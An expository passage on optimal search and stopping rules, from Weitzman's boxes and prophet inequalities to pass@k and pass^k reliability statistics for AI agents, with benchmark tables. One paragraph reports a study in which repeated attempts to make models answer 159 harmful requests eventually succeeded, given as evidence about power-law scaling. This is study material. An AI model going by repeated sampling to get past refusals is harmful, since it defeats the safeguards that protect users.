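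Someone who looks at one draw at a time can do better, because they can stop after a high early draw. If the best value so far is $y$, the next draw beats it with probability $1-y$, and then by $(1-y)/2$ on average. The expected improvement is therefore $(1-y)^2/2$, which equals the cost of 0.01 when $y = 1-\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.859. The chooser should keep drawing until a value exceeds this threshold. Each draw has a 14.1% chance of ending the search, so the search takes 7.07 draws on average and costs 0.071. The accepted value is uniformly distributed between 0.859 and 1 and averages 0.929, which leaves 0.859 after costs. This equals the threshold because a chooser who holds exactly the threshold value is indifferent between keeping it and searching on.

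Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended this rule to options that differ from one another. He imagines closed boxes with independent prizes $X_i$ from known distributions. Opening box $i$ costs $c_i$, and the searcher may stop at any time and take the best prize found so far. Each box gets a reservation price $z_i$, the value at which opening the box would just pay for itself. Without interest or delays, it solves

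$$c_i = E[\max(X_i - z_i,\,0)].$$

The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. A box's reservation price does not depend on what the other boxes contain, so the searcher can calculate each price separately.

The option to develop first can be the one that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, an organisation can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal chance. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. This version leaves out Weitzman's interest and different development times, which do not change the order. After costs, alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone 28. But alpha's reservation price is 70, because $0.5 \times (100-70) = 15$, and omega's is 140, because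 $0.2\times(240-140)=20$. The organisation should start with omega because its reservation price is higher.

Starting with omega nets 78 on average, and starting with alpha nets 75. If the organisation develops alpha first, omega is still worth trying however much alpha saves, so the organisation always pays for both. If it develops omega first, it has a one in five chance of succeeding, which avoids the cost of 15 for developing alpha.

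A box's reservation price doesn't depend on how bad its poor outcomes are, because the searcher doesn't have to accept them. Spreading out the good outcomes without changing their mean raises the reservation price, so the order of search depends on variance as well as the mean. If a box costs $c$ to open and contains a prize $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is $R - c/p$. When all the prizes are equal, the searcher should therefore start with the box that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost.

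*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, a 2023 survey named after Weitzman's term for the puzzle, describes a later way to calculate the value of the whole search. Each prize above its reservation price is lowered to that price, and the expected maximum of these capped prizes equals the best search's expected net payoff. In the example, omega counts as 140 or 0 and alpha as 70 or 55, so the best search nets an average of $0.2\times140+0.8\times62.5 = 78$. By the same method, the uniform searcher would net 0.837 on average with at most nine draws. Stopping early thus accounts for a little over half of the improvement from 0.81 to 0.859, and having no limit on draws accounts for the rest.

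Weitzman lists many features that his model leaves out, including correlated prizes, several searches at once and offers that expire, and warns that the rule does not readily generalise. The model also assumes that the searcher knows the probabilities, and in that case an extra box cannot lower the value of the best search. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, consider a searcher who does not know the probabilities and tries to keep her largest possible regret small, where regret is how much less she earns than someone who knew the contents of the boxes. Her worst case has at most one prize, in a box that she is unlikely to open early.

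More boxes can then put her off. Suppose a prize of 10 is in one of twenty boxes, each equally likely, and each box costs 1 to open. Finding the prize takes 10.5 openings on average, so the search loses money on average. With ten boxes it would take 5.5, leaving an average gain of 4.5. In Auster and Che's model, adding boxes makes the person less willing to start searching, provided that the new boxes cost at least as much to open as the cheapest existing one. They connect this with a field experiment in which shoppers were less likely to buy jam from a selection of 24 varieties than from a selection of 6. Their explanation depends on the regret criterion, and there are other explanations, but theirs implies that recommending where to start may help an overwhelmed customer more than further reducing the cost of looking.

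### Offers that do not wait

Weitzman's searcher can go back to any box she has opened, but someone selling a house often cannot go back to a bid she has refused. Suppose that independent, non-negative values $X_1,\dots,X_n$ arrive one at a time, and that the chooser knows their distributions but must accept or refuse each value for good before seeing the next. A prophet who could see all the values in advance would get the maximum, $M$. The prophet inequality is the result that the chooser can secure an expected value of at least half of $E[M]$.

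Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, attributes the result to Krengel and Sucheston in the late 1970s and credits Samuel-Cahn with showing in 1984 that a single fixed threshold is enough. The chooser accepts the first value above the threshold. One threshold that works is half the prophet's average, $\tau = E[M]/2$, and the proof is short.

Let $p$ be the probability that at least one value exceeds $\tau$. Whenever this happens, the chooser gets at least $\tau$, which contributes $p\tau$ to the average. The chooser also gets whatever the accepted value has in excess of $\tau$. When $X_i$ arrives, the chooser is still waiting unless an earlier value exceeded $\tau$, so the chance of still waiting is at least $1-p$. It is also independent of $X_i$. The expected excess is therefore at least

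$$(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^n E[\max(X_i-\tau,\,0)] \;\ge\; (1-p)\,(E[M]-\tau) \;=\; (1-p)\,\tau.$$

The inequality holds because the sum includes the excess of the largest value over $\tau$, and the last step uses $\tau=E[M]/2$. The two contributions add up to at least $p\tau+(1-p)\tau=\tau$, which is half of $E[M]$.

The median of $M$ also works as a threshold. Zhang describes a version for someone who does not know the distributions but has one past observation from each. Using the largest of these observations as the threshold still secures half on average. A seller would need only last year's bids from similar buyers, as long as the market has not changed.

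No rule can guarantee more than half in general. Livanos (2024), in *A Unified and Distribution-Optimal Analysis of the Max and Min IID Prophet*, gives the standard example. The first value is always 1. The second is $1/\varepsilon$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise 0, so it also averages 1. The chooser gets 1 on average whether she accepts the first value or waits. The prophet takes the large value when it occurs and 1 otherwise, which averages

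$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac1\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 = 2-\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the chooser gets 1 and the prophet 1.99.

This example depends on a rare jackpot that arrives last, and the chooser does much better with ordinary distributions. When all draws have the same distribution, the guarantee rises to about 74.5% for someone who may change the threshold as the end approaches. It does not rise for someone who must keep one threshold throughout and may not randomise. For that case, *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities* (2024) recounts Samuel-Cahn's proof that the guarantee approaches one half as the number of draws grows.

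Working backwards from the last draw gives the best changing threshold, which is to accept a value if it exceeds what the remaining draws are worth. Let $v_n$ be the value of having $n$ uniform draws still to come. Then $v_1 = 0.5$ and $v_{n+1} = (1+v_n^2)/2$. Ten draws are worth 0.861, while the prophet averages 0.909. The chooser should start by demanding 0.850, lower the demand gradually and accept anything above 0.5 at the second-to-last draw. Being unable to go back to earlier draws lowers the average result by only about 5%.

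A chooser who must accept or reject each draw as it comes loses more when the distribution has a heavy tail. For Pareto draws with exponent 2, the same reasoning gives $v_{n+1} = v_n + 1/v_n$. Squaring shows that $v_n^2$ grows by about 2 with each draw, so $v_n$ is roughly $\sqrt{2n}$. The expected maximum is about $\sqrt{\pi n}$, so the chooser gets about 80% of it, even when there are many draws. For the uniform and exponential distributions, Livanos shows that the chooser's share approaches 100% as draws are added.

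### Prices that do not wait

A buyer who needs one item and sees prices one at a time faces the same problem with the signs reversed. But the prophet inequality is about a ratio, and reversing the signs does not preserve ratios. If ten prices are uniform between 0 and 1, the best rule pays 0.139 on average and the prophet pays 0.091. The difference of 0.048 is 53% of what the prophet pays, whereas the seller's loss in the mirrored problem, also 0.048, was 5% of the prophet's result.

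In general, the buyer can do arbitrarily worse than the prophet. Livanos uses the same pair of variables as before. The first price is 1, and the second is $1/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise 0. Both prices average 1, so the buyer pays 1 on average under any rule. The prophet pays 1 when the second price is high and 0 otherwise, for an average of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the buyer pays a hundred times as much as the prophet on average, and the ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

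The buyer can do far worse than the prophet even when the costs have identical distributions. In the earlier example of two costs with infinite expectations, the buyer's expected cost is infinite under any rule, while the prophet pays the lower cost, which averages about 2.7. This happens because the distribution has a heavy tail. For many draws from the same uniform or exponential distribution, Livanos finds that a buyer using the best rule pays at most about twice as much as the prophet on average.

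Free cancellation would help, as it does for a traveller who books one flight and then switches to a cheaper one. Azar, Biran and Fiat (2026), in *Multi Choice Min Prophet*, calculate how many bookings such a buyer needs on average to keep the expected cost within a constant multiple of the prophet's. Only the cheapest booking counts towards the cost. The answer depends on the order in which the prices arrive:

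| Condition on the $n$ prices | Selections needed for a constant ratio |
|---|---|
| An adversary fixes the order | At least of order $n/\ln n$ on average |
| The order is random | At most of order $\ln n$ on average |
| The number of selections has a fixed limit below $n$ | No constant ratio is possible, even for identical distributions |

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, $n/\ln n$ is about 72,000 and $\ln n$ is about 14 for a million prices. In the corresponding problem with values, a chooser who may make $k$ selections and keep the best can secure more than $k/(k+1)$ of the prophet's average, which is more than half with a single selection.

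Their rule for random order uses the ratio $R$ of the lowest expected price of any single item to the prophet's expected price. The buyer sets a price limit such that, on average, $\ln R + 1$ of the prices fall below it. She books the first item below the limit and switches whenever a cheaper one appears. She also books the item with the lowest expected price when it comes up, if she has nothing yet. The rule fails to find the cheapest item only if the prices of all the items except that one are above the limit, which has a probability of at most $1/R$. In that case she pays about $R$ times the prophet's expected price, so failures add at most the prophet's expected price to her expected cost, and the total is at most twice the prophet's.

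She rarely has to switch, because in a random order the $k$th price below the limit is the lowest so far with probability $1/k$. The expected number of switches is a harmonic sum, like the lifetime of the last light bulb, so it grows only logarithmically with the number of prices below the limit. Azar, Biran and Fiat proved a bound that comes to fewer than five bookings on average if the average price is a million times the prophet's.

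An adversary can defeat this by making the early prices keep falling. A buyer who skips one then has a small chance of being stuck with a price so high that it dominates the average. This result limits what a rule can guarantee without assumptions about prices. The proof uses distributions far more extreme than any airline's fares, so ordinary travellers can expect to do better.

### The emptier of two boxes

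Looking at only two options can be nearly as good as looking at all of them when many people choose and the goal is to limit crowding in the fullest option. Suppose that $n$ balls each go into one of $n$ boxes at random. As $n$ grows, the number of balls in the fullest box grows like $\ln n/\ln\ln n$. In *Balanced Allocations*, Azar, Broder and colleagues (1999) instead draw two boxes at random for each ball and put the ball in the emptier one. The fullest box then holds only about $\ln\ln n/\ln 2$ balls, plus a constant.

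This happens because checking a second box squares the chance that a ball lands in a crowded one. With $n$ balls and $n$ boxes, at most half of the boxes can hold two or more balls. A ball becomes the third in its box only if both of its random boxes already hold at least two, and the chance of that is at most 1/4. So at most about 1/4 of the boxes end up with three or more balls, 1/16 with four or more and 1/256 with five or more. After $k$ squarings the share is at most about $2^{-2^k}$, which falls below one box in $n$ once $k$ exceeds $\log_2\log_2 n$. With only one random box per ball, the share with at least $k$ balls is roughly $1/(e\,k!)$, which falls much more slowly. This sketch ignores random variation and the dependence between levels, which a full proof has to handle.

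Mitzenmacher (1997), in *Studying Balanced Allocations with Differential Equations*, developed a way to estimate the actual loads. Let $s_k(t)$ be the share of boxes with at least $k$ balls after $tn$ balls. The next ball raises a box from $k-1$ to $k$ if both of its boxes hold at least $k-1$ but they do not both hold at least $k$, so for large $n$

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = s_{k-1}^2 - s_k^2.$$

Solving this up to $t=1$ gives the result that 23% of boxes hold at least two balls, 0.9% hold at least three and about six in a million hold at least four. The most likely loads of the fullest box follow from these shares. For one random choice, they follow instead from the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of balls in a single box when $n$ is large.

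| Balls and boxes | Fullest box, one random choice | Fullest box, emptier of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 or 6 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 or 9 | 4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 11 or 12 | 4 |

For a billion balls, *The power of two choices* (Har-Peled, 2024) also gives 4 balls in the fullest box with two choices. Its figure of 13 with one choice is a little high, since the chance that any box reaches 13 is only about 6%.

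A third look helps much less than the second. With $d$ looks, the main term is $\ln\ln n/\ln d$, so going from two to three reduces it by only about a third. Azar, Broder and colleagues prove that no other rule does better if each ball gets $d$ independent, uniformly random boxes. In *How Asymmetry Helps Load Balancing*, Vöcking does better by dividing the boxes into a left and a right half, picking one at random from each and always breaking ties in favour of the left. This makes the main term 28% smaller than with two ordinary looks, but breaking ties at random would remove the gain.

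Computer networks face this problem when they assign tasks to servers. Checking how busy every server is takes time, but sending tasks to random servers leaves some of them overloaded. Mitzenmacher's *The Power of Two Choices in Randomized Load Balancing* models tasks that arrive at random and join the shortest of a few randomly chosen queues. Service times are exponential with an average of 1, and an average of $\lambda$ tasks arrive per server in that time. If each task joins a single random queue, the share of servers with at least $k$ tasks is $s_k = \lambda^k$. If each task joins the shorter of two random queues and the number of servers is large, balancing arrivals against departures gives $s_{k+1} = \lambda s_k^2$, so $s_k = \lambda^{2^k-1}$. When servers are busy 90% of the time, tasks spend an average of 10 service times in the system with one random queue and about 2.6 with the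 shorter of two.

### Several designs at once

Searching one option at a time saves money but takes longer. In the uniform example, the search that nets 0.859 needs about seven rounds, while the batch of nine needs one. If each round reduces the value of the eventual result by 2%, the best one-at-a-time search nets 0.772 and the batch nets 0.792. At 1%, the one-at-a-time search is still slightly ahead, with 0.809 against 0.801. A small loss from delay is therefore enough to justify developing several designs in parallel. Working in small batches, with a pause after each, can save some of the money and some of the time.

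In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson argued that it can be cheaper to start several designs in parallel, learn from the early stages and continue with only the best than to commit to one design from the start. Early estimates of a design's cost and performance are often unreliable, so the one that looks most promising may be the wrong choice. Parallel development works well when the early stages cost little compared with full development and reveal a lot about the outcome.

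Suppose that the values of designs are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that building a prototype reveals a design's value. The best of two designs is on average $0.56\sigma$ better than a single design, and the third, fourth and fifth designs add $0.28\sigma$, $0.18\sigma$ and $0.13\sigma$. If each prototype costs $0.15\sigma$, the developer should build four, for a net gain of about $0.58\sigma$ over building one. The gain would be smaller if prototypes were misleading. If the designs hardly differ in value, even a second prototype may not be worth its cost.

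The sponsor of a contest pays one prize however many people compete, so the entrants bear the cost of the extra attempts. More entrants give the sponsor more results to choose from, but each person may try less hard because the chance of winning is smaller. If results vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, going from two entrants to ten adds $0.98\sigma$ to the expected best result, so the sponsor benefits only if the loss of effort lowers the average result by less than that.

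Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied this trade-off in 2011 with data on 9,661 software contests from the platform TopCoder. They used the number of fields of knowledge a problem combined to indicate how uncertain the right approach was. Adding competitors weakened everyone's incentive to make an effort but made it more likely that someone would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort was the larger effect for less uncertain problems, but the gain from extra attempts outweighed it for more uncertain ones. Uncertainty also reduced the loss of effort. A sponsor may therefore do better to limit entry when the problem is routine, but has good reason to admit many competitors when it has no obvious approach.

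## Draws that share a cause, and repeated attempts at a task

Extra contestants add less to a sponsor's expected best result if they all learned the same method, because they all do well or all do badly depending on whether the method suits the problem. The method is a common factor, a cause that several draws share and that makes them high or low together. Common factors bring the best and the worst of many draws closer to the average. They also explain why further attempts may help an AI model that solves half of its tasks a great deal, or not at all.

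### The common-factor model

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent quantities have a correlation of 0, and a quantity and its exact copy have a correlation of 1. A simple way to give $n$ normal draws the same correlation $r$ with one another is to build each from a shared part and a part of its own:

$$X_i = \sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,E_i.$$

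Here $Z$ and all the $E_i$ are independent standard normal variables. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses this form. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each draw at 1, because the squares of the two weights add up to 1.

$Z$ adds the same amount to every draw, so it has no effect on which draw is highest:

$$\max X_i = \sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,\max E_i.$$

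Since $Z$ averages zero, the expected maximum and minimum are both $\sqrt{1-r}$ times their values for independent draws. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 falls from 2.51 to 1.77, and the expected worst rises from −2.51 to −1.77.

| Expected maximum of n normal draws | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Correlation 0.1 | 1.46 | 2.38 | 3.08 |
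| Correlation 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

A hundred draws with a correlation of 0.5 have about the same expected maximum as 16 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many draws would raise the expected maximum to 2.29, and finding a different hundred with half the correlation would raise it to 2.17. So an employer who already has many applicants from one university may gain more from advertising elsewhere than from asking the same university for more.

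Negative correlation helps a chooser, but only slightly when there are many draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive the averages for any possible shared correlation from those for independent draws. The factor $\sqrt{1-r}$ still applies when $r$ is negative. But the correlation shared by $n$ draws cannot be below $-1/(n-1)$, because the variance of their sum would then be negative. For a hundred draws this limit is about −0.01, which raises the expected maximum by only half a per cent.

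*Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) gives a short proof of a related limit on how much dependence can raise the chance that at least one draw exceeds some level. Let $q$ be the sum of the draws' individual probabilities of exceeding that level. As before, the chance that at least one does is at most $q$ under any dependence, and it cannot exceed 1. For independent draws, it is at least $1-e^{-q}$. Dependence can therefore raise the chance to at most $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58, times its value under independence. The paper states this for normal draws, but the proof works for any distribution. For a hundred draws with a 1% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success is 63% if the draws are independent, 100% if exactly one draw always succeeds, and 1% if all the draws copy one another.

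A common factor also makes it much more likely that all the draws fail at once. Suppose a draw succeeds if it is above zero, so each has an even chance. A hundred independent draws all fail with probability $2^{-100}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the two parts of each draw have equal weights, so all the draws fail exactly when every $E_i$ is below $-Z$. Since $-Z$ is also a standard normal variable, independent of the $E_i$, it is the highest of the 101 variables with probability 1/101, or about 1%.

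By symmetry, the chance that all hundred succeed is also 1/101. The common factor makes the draws more likely to all succeed or all fail, which helps someone who needs every draw to succeed and hurts someone who needs only one success. For example, a builder who depends on ten suppliers is more likely to receive everything on time if the same weather affects all ten than if each supplier can be delayed by a separate cause.

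Correlation also makes the best result less predictable. The highest of a hundred independent normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.43, which rises to 0.77 at a correlation of 0.5. As draws are added, the random variation in $\max E_i$ slowly shrinks, but that in $Z$ remains. For any fixed positive correlation, the maximum is therefore approximately normal when $n$ is very large, whereas independent normal draws lead to a Gumbel limit. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* describes a similar result by Fan and Jiang for the largest of many correlation estimates. The limit there is Gumbel, normal or a combination of the two, depending on how fast the common correlation falls to zero.

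### At least one success, or all of them

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the earlier formulas for at least one yes and for all yeses give

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 34%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can test every proposed repair and keep one that works, while pass^k matters to a shop whose AI system answers the same kind of request many times a day.

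A tester does not know $p$ and has to estimate both quantities from $N$ recorded attempts, of which $C$ succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the estimators that are correct on average:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

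The symbol $\binom{a}{b}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$, and is zero if $b$ is larger than $a$. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of $k$ recorded attempts that contain at least one success, or only successes. Suppose that seven of ten attempts succeeded. Of the 120 possible groups of three, one contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 99% for pass@3 and 29% for pass^3.

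The plug-in estimate of pass^k, $(C/N)^k$, is too high on average because it can count the same recorded success more than once. With a true $p$ of 70% and ten attempts, it averages 39% for pass^3, while the true value is 34%. The correct estimator, however, gives zero whenever there are fewer than $k$ successes, so it cannot distinguish one difficult task from another.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

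Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of many tasks. A task's difficulty is a common factor for all attempts at it. In each of the three benchmarks below, the model succeeds half the time on average, but pass@5 and pass^5 are very different.

| Success probability of the tasks | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Correlation between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every task | 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
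| Evenly spread between 0 and 100% | 50% | 83% | 17% | 0.33 |
| 100% for half the tasks, 0% for the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

When the tasks are equally difficult, the model can solve almost any of them in a few attempts, but it can solve almost none of them reliably. In the benchmark where it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, retrying doesn't help, but the model can repeat every success.

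The last column gives the correlation between two attempts at one randomly chosen task, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, express it as the variance of $p$ across tasks divided by $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the average success probability. They also prove that, at a fixed $s$, unequal difficulty always lowers pass@k for two or more attempts. This is because the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, curves upwards, so its average over unequal tasks is higher than its value at the average $p$. The chance that all $k$ succeed, $p^k$, also curves upwards, so unequal difficulty raises pass^k.

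Both quantities must therefore be computed for each task and then averaged. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, a model has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of the tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, an average of 35%. The correct pass^5 is 8.2%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks, whereas applying the formula to the average would give 0.5%.

### Why extra attempts pay off so slowly

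The miss rate is the chance that none of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a single task it is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, since each attempt multiplies it by the same factor. If every task had a success probability of 10%, a hundred attempts would leave a miss rate of only 0.003%. If the probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average miss rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

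After a hundred attempts the miss rate is still about 1%, even though the average success probability is 50%. The miss rate follows a power law, since after $k$ attempts it is roughly proportional to $k^{-1}$.

After $k$ attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks with a success probability far above $1/k$, and has probably not solved those far below it. The miss rate is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a success probability below $1/k$, so it depends on how many extremely difficult tasks there are. Suppose that for small $p$ the density of success probabilities across tasks is close to $f(p) = Cp^{b-1}$, where $C$ and $b$ are positive constants. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, substitute $p = z/k$ to find the average miss rate for large $k$:

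$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp = \frac1k\int_0^k\left(1-\frac zk\right)^k f\!\left(\frac zk\right)dz \;\approx\; C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-z}z^{b-1}\,dz.$$

The approximation uses the fact that $(1-z/k)^k$ approaches $e^{-z}$. The last integral is a constant, usually written $\Gamma(b)$, so the miss rate is approximately $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$. Halving it requires $2^{1/b}$ times as many attempts, or twice as many if $b$ is 1, four times if $b$ is 0.5 and about ten times if $b$ is 0.3.

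*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of density is also necessary. Under mild technical conditions, $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$ is proportional to $k^{-b}$ for large $k$ if and only if the density of success probabilities is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. The same holds for the miss rate, which nearly equals $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$ when it is small. The theorem assumes that no sizeable group of tasks has a success probability of exactly zero. If one does, pass@k levels off at the share of tasks that are possible.

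They checked the explanation on attempts by a family of language models at 128 mathematics problems, and on attempts to make several well-known models answer 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the miss rate fell exponentially. The averages followed power laws, except for one model, Llama 3 8B, whose average miss rate on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. This exception supports the explanation, because every harmful request to this model had succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, leaving no group of extremely difficult requests to slow the fall in the average.

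The result can also be used to forecast pass@k for more attempts than anyone has made. One method extends a line fitted to the measured values of pass@k. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities and calculate pass@k from that. On simulated data with a known exponent, this made the relative error about ten times smaller. But if a thousand attempts at a task all fail, its success probability could be one in two thousand or one in a billion, so the forecast depends on an assumed shape for the distribution near zero. The earlier estimates of extreme storms from short rainfall records required a similar assumption.

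### When to try a different task

Each failure is evidence that the task is difficult. If success probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, then after $j$ failed attempts at a task, the next attempt succeeds with probability $1/(j+2)$. That is 50% for a new task, 33% after one failure and 10% after eight. Someone who wants to solve as many tasks as possible, and does not mind which, should therefore move on after every failure and return to a task only after trying every other unsolved task as many times.

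Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every attempt does at least as well as making any larger fixed number of attempts per visit, whatever the distribution of difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. Someone who stays with each task until it succeeds needs an average of 2 attempts for an easier task and 100 for a harder one, or 51 per solved task. Someone who tries each new task only once succeeds in 25.5% of attempts, and so needs about four attempts per solved task as long as new tasks remain. Moving on after each attempt resembles Weitzman's rule for boxes with equal prizes, where the searcher starts with the box that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

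The difference is largest when the power-law exponent $b$ is below 1, which Meir and colleagues describe as the common case for language models. The average number of attempts needed to solve a random task is then infinite, and the number of tasks solved by staying with each one grows only like $t^b$, where $t$ is the total number of attempts. The number solved by moving on grows in proportion to $t$ until new tasks run out. In experiments with programming, mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, the rule substantially reduced the attempts and cost needed to solve a given number of tasks. It doesn't help someone who needs one particular difficult task solved.

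### How much the attempts themselves depend on one another

The formulas so far assume that attempts at the same task are independent once the success probability is fixed. They might not be if, for example, a model performed unusually well or badly for a whole session. Bay and Yearick tested this on data from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than it would by chance. The correlation from such variation was about 0.0007, compared with 0.40 from differences in difficulty between problems.

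For this model, almost all the dependence between attempts came from the tasks. This is limited evidence about AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software), because it comes from one small model answering mathematics questions at one setting. Agents' attempts could also depend on each other because they share a broken tool, or because one attempt changes a file that the next one needs.

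The correlation from difficulty limits how much a tester can learn about a model's average performance by repeating the same tasks. If $n$ attempts at a task have correlation $\rho$, their average has the same variance as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts at different tasks. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho$ at 0.5, ten attempts at one task are worth 1.8 attempts at different tasks, and no number of attempts is worth more than 2. On two mathematics benchmarks with two larger Llama models, Bay and Yearick estimated correlations between 0.41 and 0.61. The 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem were therefore worth only about two, and the testers would have learned more from additional problems.

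Treating repeated attempts at a task as independent makes results look more precise than they are. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average success rate (its typical sampling error) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 different tasks gave 2.5 points. The larger figure applies when the 20 tasks are a random sample from a wider population and the tester wants the average for that population. A tester who cares only about those 20 tasks can make the average as precise as desired by running more attempts at each.

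The limit of $1/\rho$ does not apply to finding one success. For 98% to 100% of problems in the same mathematics data, at least one of the 10,000 attempts was correct. This is useful only if the correct answer can be identified, which is a separate problem.

### How consistently AI agents succeed

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran several programming agents ten times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in software projects. The table shows their results for two of the agents and what the formulas would predict if all 500 tasks were equally difficult.

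| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The same average with equal tasks | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| The same average with equal tasks | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both agents gained much less from retrying than the simple formula predicts, and repeated their successes much more often. Even so, the number of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved on every one of five attempts was less than half the number it solved on a single attempt.

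The score for the whole benchmark also varied between identical runs. The best of ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above the worst, depending on the agent and setting. A developer who publishes only the best run would therefore report a higher score without having improved the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes about nine runs of each agent.

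Runs still varied when the models were set to always choose the most likely next word. Small rounding differences in the computation can change a word, which then affects everything that follows. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or word fragments). Then one searched a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded.

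More capable models show the same gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. In each task, the model talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records through software tools. An attempt succeeds only if the final records contain every required change and no others. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

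| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 tasks (79%) | 241 tasks (48%) | 160 tasks (32%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) | 334 (66%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 (87%) | 82 (16%) | 358 (71%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) | 129 (25%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) | 408 (80%) |
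| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 (89%) | 38 (7%) | 415 (82%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but they resemble opposite ends of the earlier table of unequal tasks. Astra solved most tasks either every time or never, while Kimi-K3 solved four fifths of the tasks only some of the time. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice for someone who can check the result and start again, because it solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with Astra's 71%. Astra solved more than three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts, so it would better suit someone who needs the same task done correctly every time.

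The share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts is a better basis for comparing models than the published pass^20 figures. Li and colleagues use the plug-in estimate, which counts a task with 19 successes as $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of a solved task. This gives Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6%, although it solved only 13.4% of the tasks every time. For Claude Opus 5, the two figures are equal. A model with a true success probability of 86% on a task would still succeed in all 20 attempts about one time in twenty, so 20 successes do not prove that a task is safe to automate.

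Some of the inconsistency comes from the test itself. The simulated customer's wording changes between attempts, and a technical error counts as a failure. If such errors randomly caused 1% of attempts to fail, even a perfect agent would succeed in all 20 attempts on only 82% of tasks. Real customers and software also vary, so part of this inconsistency would remain in practice.

### What retrying requires

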